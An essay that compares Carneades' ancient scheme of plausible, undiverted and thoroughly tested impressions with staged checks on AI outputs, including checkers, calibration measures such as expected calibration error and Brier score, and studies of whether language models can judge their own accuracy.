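# Carneades' three degrees of plausibility and the staged checking of AI outputs

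## Carneades and the problem of acting without certainty

Carneades (214 to 129/8 BCE) was a Greek philosopher who headed the Academy, the school Plato founded in Athens, when its members argued against every claim to certain knowledge. He is best known for his account of how people can act sensibly without certainty. The account concerns impressions, which are how things appear to a person, as when a coiled shape looks like a snake. People follow the impressions that seem true to them, and they test an impression more thoroughly when more depends on it. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision, because an AI system's output, meaning anything it produces that someone may act on, can look right and be wrong. Someone has to decide how much to check it before using it.

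Suppose a shop asks an AI system for a program to remove duplicate customer records from its database. The system writes a short, readable program that finds records with the same name and postal address, keeps the newest and deletes the rest. A manager reads it, tries it on two hundred records and gets what she wanted. But her sample included neither of two customers named Thomas Reed, a father and son who share an address, and on the full database the program deletes the father's account. A slightly longer program that also compared dates of birth would have kept both accounts and given exactly the same result on her sample, so she could not have known from the trial which of the two programs she had.

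Carneades and his opponents fought over cases of this shape, with twins, eggs and statues where the shop has customer records.

### The man and the sources

Carneades came from Cyrene, a Greek-speaking city on the North African coast. In Athens he studied at the Academy and also with Diogenes of Babylon, the head of the Stoics, the rival school that became his main target. Chrysippus had contributed most to the Stoic system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) records his remark that without Chrysippus there would have been no Carneades. By 155 BCE Carneades was head of the Academy, and Athens sent him to Rome with the heads of two other schools to plead the city's case before the senate. He is said to have spoken there in defence of justice one day and against it the next. Historians have doubted every part of that story, though the Academy certainly did argue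 both sides of questions.

Carneades wrote no philosophy. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, mentions some letters to a king of Cappadocia and says his pupils wrote everything else. One pupil, Clitomachus, reportedly wrote 400 books on Carneades' teaching, all now lost. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, adds that Clitomachus admitted he had never worked out what Carneades believed.

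Most of what survives comes through two later writers. Cicero, the Roman statesman of the first century BCE, set out the dispute as a conversation in *Academica* (Rackham's translation, 1933). The general Lucullus attacks the Academy with arguments he had learned from Antiochus, a former Academic who had adopted largely Stoic views, and Cicero replies. Cicero had studied under Philo of Larissa, a later head of the Academy who was less strict about holding opinions than Clitomachus was, and Obdrzalek thinks Philo's teaching shaped Cicero's reading of Carneades. But Cicero sides with Clitomachus against Philo on whether Carneades really accepted that a wise person may hold opinions.

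The other writer is Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. His *Against the Logicians* gives the most detailed surviving description of Carneades' tests. But Sextus was a rival of the Academics. He belonged to the Pyrrhonists, sceptics who claimed to keep inquiring where others had stopped. As Frede points out in *The Sceptics*, the Pyrrhonists had some trouble justifying their separate existence unless the Academics differed from them radically. Sextus accordingly classes the Academics as people who assert that nobody can discover the truth, in a passage summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). That conflicts with Cicero's report that Carneades applied the statement "nothing can be known" even to itself. Sextus is therefore a doubtful witness to how firmly Carneades held his views, though he had less reason to distort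 the tests themselves.

### The impression that could not be false

The Stoics thought that a person can tell from some impressions themselves that they are true. Zeno of Citium, the school's founder, set three conditions for what the Stoics called a cognitive impression: it comes from a real object, reproduces that object accurately, and is of a kind that could not have come from anything else. The first two conditions make the impression true, and the third is supposed to let a person tell that it is true, by a clarity that no false impression ever has. Cicero imagines that Zeno added the third condition in response to Arcesilaus, who led the Academy about a century before Carneades. In Cicero's account, Arcesilaus asks whether a true impression would still qualify if a false one could have exactly the same form, and Zeno sees that it would not.

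A great deal rested on that clause. To assent, in the vocabulary of both schools, is to accept an impression as true. Someone who assented only to cognitive impressions would never accept a false one, and the Stoics defined their ideal wise person as someone who manages this. The Academics replied with an argument that Obdrzalek lays out in five steps, here in slightly different words:

1. Some impressions are true and others are false.
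2. No false impression is cognitive.
3. For any true impression, there could be a false one just like it.
4. If nobody can find a difference between two impressions, it cannot be that one is cognitive and the other is not.
5. Therefore no impression is cognitive.

By step 3, every true impression has a possible false counterpart that is indistinguishable from it. Step 2 rules out the false impression, and step 4 then rules out the true one as well. Since step 2 already rules out all false impressions, no impressions remain.

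According to Cicero, everyone accepted steps 2 and 4, and only Epicurus, who held that the senses never deceive, denied step 1. The dispute was over step 3, which the Academics defended partly with examples of lookalikes. A man sees Publius Servilius and takes him for his double, Quintus. The sculptor Lysippus could have cast a hundred Alexanders from the same bronze with the same tools, and a ring pressed a hundred times into wax leaves a hundred seals that nobody can tell apart. The Stoics answered that no two things are exactly alike, not even hairs or grains of sand, and that an expert can learn to see the difference. They cited a poultry-keeper on Delos who could recognise individual eggs. Cicero grants that no two things are exactly alike, but replies that a difference is no use to someone who cannot detect it.

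The other defence appealed to dreams and madness. Lucullus objected that such impressions are weaker than waking ones and that people reject them afterwards. Cicero replied that the question is how things looked at the time. In Euripides' play, Hercules shoots his own sons, believing them to be his enemy's, and the false impression moves him just as a true one would have.

Antiochus had a cleverer objection, which reportedly troubled Philo more than any other. He argued that step 1 assumes a difference between true and false impressions, while step 3 seems to deny it. The reply in Cicero is that true and false impressions do differ, but people have no mark in the impression itself by which to tell them apart. That seems right. The argument therefore removes only the guarantee that an impression is true, and doesn't show that most impressions are false or that all are equally doubtful. The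 Stoics could also go on rejecting step 3 without contradicting themselves, though doing so required some commitments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly disputable.

The shop's two programs illustrate the reply to Antiochus. They differ by a line that anyone can read, and only one is correct, but the results on the two hundred records don't show that difference. Unlike the Stoic, the manager can go back and look for the missing line, though she would have to think of fathers and sons first.

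### "Then nobody could act"

The Stoics replied with a practical objection, which Obdrzalek, following Gisela Striker, divides into two versions. The first is that without cognitive impressions people have no standard by which to choose, so they cannot lead an orderly life. The second concerns withholding assent. On the Stoic account of action, a person has an impression, assents to it, feels an impulse and moves, so anyone who never assents never moves. Cicero's Lucullus makes both arguments. He compares the mind to a pair of scales, which must sink when loaded, and accuses the Academics of overthrowing life from its foundations.

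Carneades answered both versions by separating two questions that the Stoics had treated as one: whether an impression is cognitive and, as Cicero reports from Clitomachus, whether it is plausible, meaning that it appears true to the person who has it, whether or not it is true. Even if no impressions are cognitive, as the Academy argued, just as many are plausible. A wise man who boards a ship does not know that he will arrive, but with four miles to go, a good helmsman and a calm sea, it seems to him that he will, so he sails. He is "not a statue carved out of stone", and plausible impressions are enough to move him to act, though Carneades' successors disagreed about whether following them amounts to assent. Some plausible impressions will be false, but according to Sextus, Carneades held that this happens rarely and that people already regulate their judgments and actions by what holds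 for the most part. When the matter is serious and time allows, they can also compare the impression with others and examine the conditions in which it arose.

Lucullus objected that no one can recognise what resembles the truth without a mark by which to recognise the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* still counts this as a major difficulty for reading Carneades as a theorist of what is probably true. Carneades' best reply relies on the phrase "for the most part". A sailor does not need an infallible sign of a safe voyage if calm-weather crossings of four miles have nearly always ended well. This reply depends on a record of success, and different kinds of plausible impression have different records. Long experience supports trust in eyesight at ten paces in daylight, but not automatically in a program that reads well.

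It is as unclear now as it was to Clitomachus whether Carneades believed in this scheme or built it to show the Stoics that their theory had a workable rival. The scheme can be judged without knowing which.

### Models, checkers and pipelines

A language model, the kind of AI system that wrote the shop's program, produces text by continuing it. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. In use, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. This cycle alone does not compare the finished program with the shop's actual customers,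 but many systems can also get outside evidence by running code or looking things up while they work.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for long, many-step tasks, describe the model as a source of proposals. Each proposed step may be reasonable on its own while the whole goes wrong, because later steps build on earlier ones and tend to stay consistent with an early mistake. They sketch this with an equation,

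e(t+1) = J(t) · e(t) + ε(t),

where e(t) is the distance between the solution so far and the correct one at step t, ε(t) is the new error that the step adds, and J(t) describes how the step stretches or shrinks the error already present. In the simplest case J is a single number. At 1.2 per step, an early error is about six times as large after ten steps; at 0.8 it has shrunk to about a tenth. The equation is an aid to thinking and they did not measure it in any model, but the shop's program fits the pattern. Once the model has taken "duplicate" to mean "same name and address", every later line can be faultless and the father's account still disappears.

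A checker is a program, another AI model or a person that accepts or rejects an output. It can accept a wrong output (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false rejection). Cai and colleagues warn that checkers can be exploited, and that several AI agents working together may share one error. Asking a model for more attempts reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that all the attempts share. If every attempt relies on the same wrong definition of "duplicate", their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

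A pipeline is a fixed sequence of checks that an output must pass before anyone uses it. In the shop's pipeline, software might first confirm that the program is valid code. The program would then have a trial run on a copy of the database, a second AI model would read the code for mistakes, and finally the manager would approve or refuse it.

The comparison between such a pipeline and Carneades' scheme is this report's own analogy, not an established doctrine in the study of ancient philosophy or in engineering. The ancient texts concern a person's impressions, and an output is not an impression. The manager has the impression when she reads the code and it seems to her that it will do the job. "Plausible" in Carneades' sense describes how the output strikes her, not how the model arrived at it. His scheme is also more flexible than a pipeline, since the person decides each time how far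 to take the testing.

The comparison therefore has to cover each stage's inputs, what the stage can detect and whether a machine can run it. The trial run takes the program and a copy of the database as inputs. It can detect a crash, or a fall in the number of customers beyond a limit the shop has set, and a machine can run it unaided. It cannot detect that the second Thomas Reed was a different man unless the copy holds a detail that distinguishes the two, such as a date of birth, and somebody has thought to compare it.

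## The three degrees in the ancient reports

Sextus' account of Carneades' tests fills twenty-four short paragraphs of *Against the Logicians*. It comes after Carneades' argument against all earlier philosophers that reason, the senses and impressions all sometimes deceive people, so none of them is an unfailing standard of truth. For the conduct of life he offered three more modest standards, each stricter than the last. The first is that an impression is plausible. The second is that it is also undiverted, meaning that no accompanying impression contradicts it. The third is that it is also thoroughly tested, meaning that the person has examined the accompanying impressions and the conditions of viewing one by one.

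### Truth and the appearance of truth

Sextus begins by saying that every impression comes from something and occurs in someone. Suppose a man looks across the forum and seems to see Publius Servilius. His impression is true in relation to its object if the person is Publius, and false if it is his double, Quintus. In relation to the man himself, the impression either appears true or doesn't. This gives four possible cases. Nobody follows an impression that doesn't appear true, even if it is true, as when Publius walks past in a false beard. In the remaining two cases the impression appears true, and it is plausible whether it is actually true or false.

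According to Sextus, the Academics used "plausible" for what appears true and is true, for what appears true but is false, and for whatever appears true, whether or not it is. Carneades' standard is the third sense, because it is the only one a person can apply without already knowing whether the thing is true.

Some impressions appear true only faintly, as when the object is tiny or far away, or the viewer has weak eyes. Carneades set these aside because neither the impression nor its object is clear enough to lead anyone to accept it. Sextus is slightly inconsistent here, since a few lines earlier he called everything that appears true plausible, and now he says that faint impressions do not persuade. The remaining impressions are vivid to different degrees, so one can be more plausible than another.

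Carneades' claim that plausible impressions are true "for the most part" applies to these vivid ones, not to everything that strikes someone as true. Obdrzalek gives a better reason for the claim than the appeal to how people already live. Carneades seems to count an impression as vivid when the person receives it in good conditions, with the object close and the air clear, and these conditions are decent but imperfect grounds for accepting it. That would explain why clear impressions are usually true. It would also limit the claim to cases in which a clear appearance and good grounds go together, which they don't always do, since a good forged banknote looks as sharp as a real one.

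The claim also depends on a record of success, which someone can compile only by going back and checking. The lowest degree therefore seems to get some of its credibility from the higher ones, though Sextus doesn't put it that way.

### Impressions in company

Sextus compares impressions to a chain because none occurs alone and each hangs from another. Someone who sees a man also takes in his colour, size, shape, movement, talk, clothes and shoes, and around him the air, the light, the sky, the ground and his friends. These linked impressions form the concurrence. When none of them appears false and all of them together appear true, the original impression is undiverted, and the person trusts it more. Here too, one impression can be more undiverted than another.

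Sextus gives the example of Socrates. People believe that they are looking at Socrates because he has his usual colour, size, shape, opinions and ragged cloak, and because he is in a place where nobody is indistinguishable from him. They can see the cloak and hear the opinions, but they have to know beforehand that he has no double nearby. This last condition addresses the Academy's own stock examples of indistinguishable twins, eggs and statues, because if Socrates had a double in town, every visible feature could match and the impression could still be false.

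In the second example, a doctor diagnoses fever from several signs together: temperature, pulse, soreness to the touch, flushing and thirst. A fast pulse or a high temperature alone is not enough. The Greek word for concurrence is *syndromê*, which medicine still uses as "syndrome".

Five signs are better evidence of fever than one only to the extent that they would be unlikely to occur together in a healthy person. A man who has just run a few miles in the midday heat has hot skin, a racing pulse, a red face and a thirst, all from a single harmless cause. A doctor who only counted signs would find four of the five and might suspect a fever. Asking about soreness, the one sign the runner lacks, would be more informative. Sextus doesn't discuss this. His definition requires only that nothing in the concurrence conflict with the impression. That is a weak requirement when the accompanying impressions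 are few or all depend on the same thing. It is much stronger when the concurrence contains something that would probably have looked wrong if the impression had been false.

### Examining each impression in turn

At the second degree a person needs only to find no conflict among the accompanying impressions. At the third he scrutinises each one. Sextus compares this to citizens in an assembly examining each prospective magistrate or judge to see whether he deserves to be trusted with the post. Dillon (2016), in *Carneades the Socratic*, identifies the practice as the *dokimasia* of classical Athens, a searching examination of incoming office-holders, and doubts that Sextus could have met anything like it in the Roman Empire. If Dillon is right, the comparison probably came from Carneades' circle, which is a small reason to think that this part of the report is old.

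The comparison is apt because citizens who examine a candidate want to know whether he is fit to make decisions later, and someone at the third degree wants to know whether each accompanying impression is fit to support the main one. For example, the air between a viewer and Socrates was already part of the concurrence at the second degree, where it was enough that nothing about it seemed wrong. At the third degree, the viewer checks whether the air is murky.

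Sextus gives the questions for a case of seeing:

| Condition | Question to ask about it |
|---|---|
| The person judging | Is their eyesight dull? |
| The thing judged | Is it too small? |
| The medium | Is the air murky? |
| The distance | Is it too great? |
| The interval | Is it confused? |
| The place | Is it immense? |
| The time | Is it too quick? |
| The state of mind | Does the person seem mad? |
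| The activity | Is it inadmissible? |

His opening list has a tenth item, "manner", for which he gives no question. It is also hard to say what an inadmissible activity would be. Most of the other items are clear. Three of them, the small object, the long distance and the weak eyes, are the same causes that make an impression faint. A vivid impression suggests that the object's size, its distance and the person's eyesight are adequate, and a person at the third degree checks them.

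A person checking an impression relies on further impressions, such as that the air is clear and that his eyes are sound. A Stoic would want this series to end in an impression that could not be false. Carneades did not need it to end, because he claimed only that people have more reason to trust an impression after examining it in this way. Obdrzalek notes that even a thoroughly tested impression can be false. For example, when Sextus sums up the third degree, he adds a check that the person is awake, but by the Academy's own argument from dreams, a person can pass this check while asleep.

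The boundary between the second and third degrees is not sharp. Dillon illustrates it with Socrates moved to modern Dublin, where a colleague sees him coming out of Whelan's, a bar he never uses. The colleague looks again, crosses the road and finds that his walk, talk, nose and dress are all correct. Dillon places this check at the second degree, along with the good light and the colleague's sound senses. The third degree begins when the colleague asks what Socrates was doing there and learns that he had gone to meet a man with interesting views on morality. Sextus, however, lists the light and the senses under the third degree. Dillon's version is still attractive, because a clever impersonator would pass an inspection in any light but might slip up when asked about the bar.

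### The rope and the snake

Sextus ends by saying that the choice among the degrees depends on the stakes and the time available. His example of someone with time to spare is a man who finds a coil of rope in an unlit room.

The man supposes that the coil is a snake and jumps over it. He acts on the plausible impression alone, which is sensible enough, since a needless jump takes very little effort.

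Then he turns round and sees that the coil isn't moving. Snakes generally move, so this counts against his first impression, and he inclines to think it is not a snake.

Next he remembers that snakes go stiff in the winter cold. He has observed nothing new about the coil, but its stillness is now weaker evidence that it is a rope, because a cold snake would also lie still.

So the man prods the coil with a stick and, after examining the impression from all sides, accepts that the coil is not a snake. Sextus doesn't say how the coil responded, but presumably it did nothing.

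Some invented figures illustrate how much the thought about winter matters. Suppose the man starts with a 20 percent chance that the coil is a snake, and that ropes always lie still. If snakes in warm weather lie still 30 percent of the time, finding the coil motionless lowers the chance to about 7 percent. If snakes in the cold lie still 90 percent of the time, it lowers the chance only to about 18 percent. But if a motionless snake, even a cold one, stirs 80 percent of the time when prodded, then prodding the coil and getting no response lowers the chance from 18 percent to about 4. This arithmetic is a modern gloss, since Carneades attached no numbers to plausibility and Dillon warns against reading statistical probability into the word, but it does explain why the man goes for the stick.

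Prodding the coil with the stick differs from the earlier checks because it makes something happen. When the man turns back to look, he makes a fresh observation, but the coil would have lain there in the same way whether he looked or not. He then compares what he sees with his first impression and with what he knows about snakes. These checks use only what is already in the room and his memory, and in winter that evidence fits a snake nearly as well as a rope. Two things that look alike in the dark may respond differently to the stick, and the response is evidence that did not exist until he produced it. He still needed the thought about the cold to know which difference to look for. The manager of the shop is in much the same position with her program. She can read it again, or she can make up two customers named Thomas Reed at one address and see what the program does to them.

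Prodding it is not conclusive either, since a snake might be too cold to move. In Dillon's version, the man then fetches a lantern, "as one should have done in the first place", takes a good look, and puts the rope on a shelf.

Modern readers divide the story among the degrees in different ways. Walton, Tindale and Gordon (2014), in *Applying Recent Argumentation Methods to Some Ancient Examples of Plausible Reasoning*, find all three in it. In their reading, the snake is the first hypothesis, the lack of movement makes the man switch to the hypothesis that it is a rope, and prodding it with the stick is a test that confirms this. Dillon assigns the man's inclination to think it isn't a snake to the first degree, and thinks Sextus has merged the two higher degrees. Sextus offers the story as an example of the third degree only. The man first has a plausible impression of a snake, but that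 impression fails and he ends up trusting that it isn't a snake, so the story doesn't follow a single impression up through the three degrees.

It is also uncertain whether the example is Carneades' own. Dillon thinks it goes back to the Academy. Aklan (2018), in *The Snake and Rope Analogy in Greek and Indian Philosophy*, thinks it more likely that Sextus supplied it, because Cicero never mentions it. Cicero's silence is weak evidence, since Sextus generally gives much more detail. Aklan also shows that the mistake was familiar. In a proverb attributed to Aesop, a man once bitten by a snake fears even a rope, and a Greek handbook on style, probably from the second century BCE, lists mistaking a leather strap for a snake among comic false alarms. Carneades or Sextus could have taken the example from many sources, and its origin doesn't affect the scheme.

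### Testing second, comparison last

Sextus Empiricus gives a much shorter account in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, where the two higher degrees change places. The lowest degree is the simply plausible impression, the next is the plausible and tested one, and the highest is the impression that is plausible, tested and undiverted. Sextus uses the rope example again, without the stick or the winter cold. The rope looks like a snake to someone who enters the dark room in a hurry. It looks like a rope to someone who looks round carefully and checks its stillness, colour and other peculiarities, and that impression is plausible and tested.

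Sextus illustrates the top degree with the story of Admetus, whose wife Alcestis had died. Heracles brought her back from the underworld and showed her to him. Admetus's impression of Alcestis was plausible, tested and true, but he drew back from accepting it because he knew that she was dead. The illustration is odd because the impression never reaches the top degree. It shows only how an impression can pass its tests and then be rejected when a person compares it with everything else they believe.

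Scholars generally follow the longer account. Allen (1994), in *Academic Probabilism and Stoic Epistemology*, calls the evidence on this part of Carneades' thought "frequently confusing and sometimes self-contradictory", so scholars have to choose between the accounts. Dillon prefers *Against the Logicians* because the summary in the *Outlines* is generally less accurate. Obdrzalek prefers the longer account because it is more detailed and its order makes better sense. An impression may agree with the others without the person doing anything, whereas thorough testing is an active investigation by someone who wants as much certainty as he can get, so it takes more effort and naturally comes later.

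That seems right as a reading of Carneades, though the second reason is weaker than it looks. People also search for contradictions on purpose, which can be hard work. A magistrate looking for conflicts between a witness's story and a year of shipping records may take longer than the man with the stick.

Even if an impression must eventually pass both the comparison with a person's other impressions and the test, the order matters when the two disagree. In the longer account, the comparison comes early and takes little effort. A person drops an impression that conflicts with his others before testing it, so he never learns how well it would have done. In the shorter account, he tests the impression first and can still reject it after a good result because it conflicts with something else he believes. The value of rejecting it then depends on whether that belief deserves more trust than the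 test.

Testing also adds new impressions to the concurrence, such as the one from prodding with the stick, and these may conflict with the others. A person who made all his comparisons before testing would miss such a conflict. It therefore makes sense to compare again after each test, although Sextus describes no second comparison in either book.

### Helen on the shore

The longer account uses a different story about someone who rejects a true impression, and Sextus places it at the second degree. Menelaus sailed from Troy with a phantom that he took for his wife Helen. He landed on the island of Pharos, off Egypt, and saw the real Helen there. His impression of her was true, but he did not trust it because he thought he had left Helen on the ship.

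Aklan uses both stories to explain the Greek word *aperispastos*, which has been translated as "irreversible" and "not turned away" and is translated here as "undiverted". In each story, something the man already believes diverts him from accepting a new impression. Neither belief comes from the scene in front of him. Nothing about the woman on Pharos looks wrong, but Menelaus doubts her because he believes he left Helen on the ship. The concurrence must therefore include what a person remembers as well as what he can see, so the same impression may be undiverted for one person but not for another who knows more or is more mistaken.

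The two men go wrong in different ways. Menelaus' belief was false from the start, since the Helen on the ship was never Helen. Admetus was right that his wife had died, but he wrongly assumed that she must still be dead, which is about as safe an assumption as anyone makes. Any rule that would have prevented Admetus' mistake would probably have made him easy for impostors to deceive.

Menelaus would have done better to send someone to the ship, which was not far away, to examine the other Helen. If Helen cannot be in two places, at least one of his two impressions was false, but the conflict did not show which. He trusted the older one. By Carneades' own standard, the conflict counted equally against both, so he had grounds to trust neither until he had looked further.

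In the order of the longer account, the degrees are these:

| Degree | What the person examines | By what act | What error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The impression alone | Noticing that it appears true, clearly and strongly | It appears true and is false, like the snake in the dark room |
| Plausible and undiverted | The concurrence, including what the person already believes | Comparing these impressions with the first one and looking for conflict | Everything agrees and is wrong together, as with a perfect double of Socrates; or a false belief turns away a true impression, as with Menelaus |
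| Plausible, undiverted and thoroughly tested | Each accompanying impression, and the conditions of viewing | Going over them one by one and, where possible, doing something that produces new evidence, like prodding with a stick | The test comes out the same either way, as with a snake too cold to stir; or the person cannot tell that a check has failed, as when he dreams that he is awake |

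## First degree: an output that is plausible on its own

At Carneades' first degree, a person relies on a single impression without comparing it with anything else. People often treat AI outputs this way, using an answer because it seems right when they read it. Several automatic checks also assess one output at a time and return a number or a verdict. Only a person can find an output plausible in Carneades' sense, but a number might be a better guide than the reader's impression, and researchers have measured how good a guide it is.

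### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a firm uses a language model to copy details from scanned invoices into its accounts, and the model copies a total of 1,570 as 1,750.

The check that takes the least computation uses the model's own probabilities. Given the request and the finished answer, software can list the probability that the model gave to each piece of text in the answer. If the five pieces of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.99, their product is about 0.61. Long answers nearly always have tiny products, so researchers often use an average per piece instead, which here is about 0.91.

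Neither figure measures the chance that the answer is true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia keeps its capital at Canberra" make the same claim, but the second wording is rarer and will probably score lower. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses this kind of probability to study how well models can monitor their own accuracy, and calls it "a fluency measure" that reflects the model's general habits as well as the quality of the answer. Written reasoning adds another problem, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, C has a high probability in the final answer mainly because of that earlier line.

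Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) added to each four-option question a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess. This method works even with commercial models whose owners keep the probabilities private. But the model generates the number as text, just as it does the answer, and the numbers show some human habits. In one of Michael and colleagues' tasks, six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91 percent of the time.

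Ordinary code can check an output's form. COVE, which Shrivastava and Dharmala (2026), in *COVE*, built at the technology company Infosys, does this for invoices among other documents. It expects fields for the invoice number, date, supplier, line items and total. The output goes in, along with a stored description of valid outputs, and COVE calculates

score = 0.4 × (same arrangement of fields) + 0.3 × (overlap in field names) + 0.3 × (overlap in types of value).

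It accepts anything above 0.3. An output with the right fields, correctly arranged, scores 0.7 even if every value is of the wrong type, such as a word where the total should be. Another component checks the types separately. COVE combines its checks into a pass or fail and a confidence figure, and the whole process takes about a quarter of a millisecond. The wrong total of 1,750 passes these checks of form because it is a number where a number is expected.

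With COVE, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 45.2 to 82.1 percent on 1,020 text examples. Much of this gain doesn't come from checking, because COVE also adds a list of the fields and a worked example to the request before the model receives it. Accuracy was 66.8 percent without this step and 73.4 percent without the comparison against stored outputs. The figures come from single runs with one model. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, accuracy stayed near 20 percent even with COVE, since a check of structure cannot correct a model that misreads the page. Such a check is also of little use for free-form writing, which has hardly any structure to check.

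A second model can check the finished answer against the request and return a score or verdict based on meaning as well as form. It might flag "Payment Overdue" as an unlikely name for a supplier. But if it is given only the copied text, it can't tell whether 1,750 should be 1,570. Shrivastava and Dharmala also point out that a model's wrong verdict is much harder to trace than a failure in code, which a person can read through to find the cause.

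Michael and colleagues tried a version of this check. They gave eleven models question-and-answer pairs, each with a short passage, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Roughly half the answers were deliberately false. The models' ratings tended to be too high, which in a pipeline would let false answers pass the check.

### Ninety percent sure

A confidence of 90 percent is useful only if someone has checked how often answers with that confidence are right. Calibration is the match between the confidence assigned to answers and the share that are right. If a model assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 700 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

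Real answers come with many different levels of confidence, so researchers sort them into bands, find the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contain more answers. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bands, N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in band b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence. The 1,000 answers all fall in one band, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If the model also gave 1,000 answers at 60 percent confidence and 600 of those were right, the second band would have no gap and the ECE would fall to 0.10.

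A low ECE does not show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If someone relabelled the original 1,000 answers as 70 percent confident, the ECE would be zero, but nobody would be any closer to knowing which 300 were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any constant confidence that equals overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also use other measures, such as the AUROC and the Brier score. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. Relabelling the 1,000 answers improves the Brier score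 only from 0.25 to 0.21.

This is a stricter standard than Carneades set. He claimed that vivid impressions are true for the most part, and 700 correct out of 1,000 fits that claim, even if a firm that relied on the number expected 100 errors and got 300.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished questions, three times each. Some were puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Others asked for calculations, for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. These are some of the results:

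| Who answered | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse, although all of them were right far more often than a guesser would be. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated confidence either near 25 percent or above 80 percent for nearly all its answers, and the high figures were only weakly related to which answers were right. The best models were about as well calibrated as the volunteer, though there was only one volunteer.

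Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six larger question sets. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and answered 79 percent of questions correctly. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, a model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The true chance comes from American life tables. The models' average estimate of the chance of being within one year was 34 percent, while the true chance was about 10 percent. For twenty years, their average estimate was 80.5 percent and the true chance was 92 percent.

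Confidence therefore moved in the right direction but not far enough, as it does in people. An average over easy and hard questions can hide this, because overconfidence on hard questions partly cancels underconfidence on easy ones. The five reasoning models, which their makers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the life-table task, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

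### Crisp digits from a smudged page

The conditions that make an impression faint in Sextus' account, such as distance or weak eyes, also make the viewer more likely to be wrong. Faintness is therefore a useful warning, and a man who can barely make out a figure across the harbour usually knows that he is seeing it poorly.

Fluent text carries no such warning. A model that misreads a smudged total still writes 1,750 in clear digits, and it can describe an invented court case in the same orderly prose as a real one. Training has made its wording smooth even on subjects that the training text barely covered. Likely wording has some connection to truth, since the model is likely to write a fact that many texts report correctly, but it is also likely to repeat a common mistake for the same reason.

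Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) build a general argument on this difference in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words. Nothing in that procedure separates true continuations from false ones, so the output matches the facts only when the probable wording happens to be true or when an outside source constrains it. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

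People are prone to this because fluency and confidence are reasonable signs of familiarity and competence in ordinary conversation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. A reader who judges a language model's output the same way is assuming a link between fluency or confidence and competence that may not exist.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that models entirely lack metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own knowledge, so a model's "I'm not sure" doesn't reflect any internal signal. The evidence is mostly against this claim. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) compares the accuracy of models' answers at low, medium and high stated confidence. In most models, accuracy generally rose with confidence, whether the model stated its confidence before or after solving the problem.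 *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the numbers models compute internally contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that the models' stated confidence corresponded to a nearly unrelated pattern in those numbers. So they seem to be wrong that there is no signal, but partly right that a model's words about its confidence don't reflect it.

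It is less clear how much of the signal concerns the particular model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked twenty models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each of several thousand questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When Moran and Whiting set aside the questions on which all the models agreed, the connection between confidence and performance collapsed. A model's assessment of itself matched another model's performance about as well as it matched its own. Reasoning models seemed to judge their own ability better in mathematics, but only because they tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

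A warning that a question is of a difficult kind is useful even if it contains no information specific to the model that gives it. The warning doesn't help when a question looks easy, such as how to remove duplicate customers from a shop's database, but the model gets it wrong.

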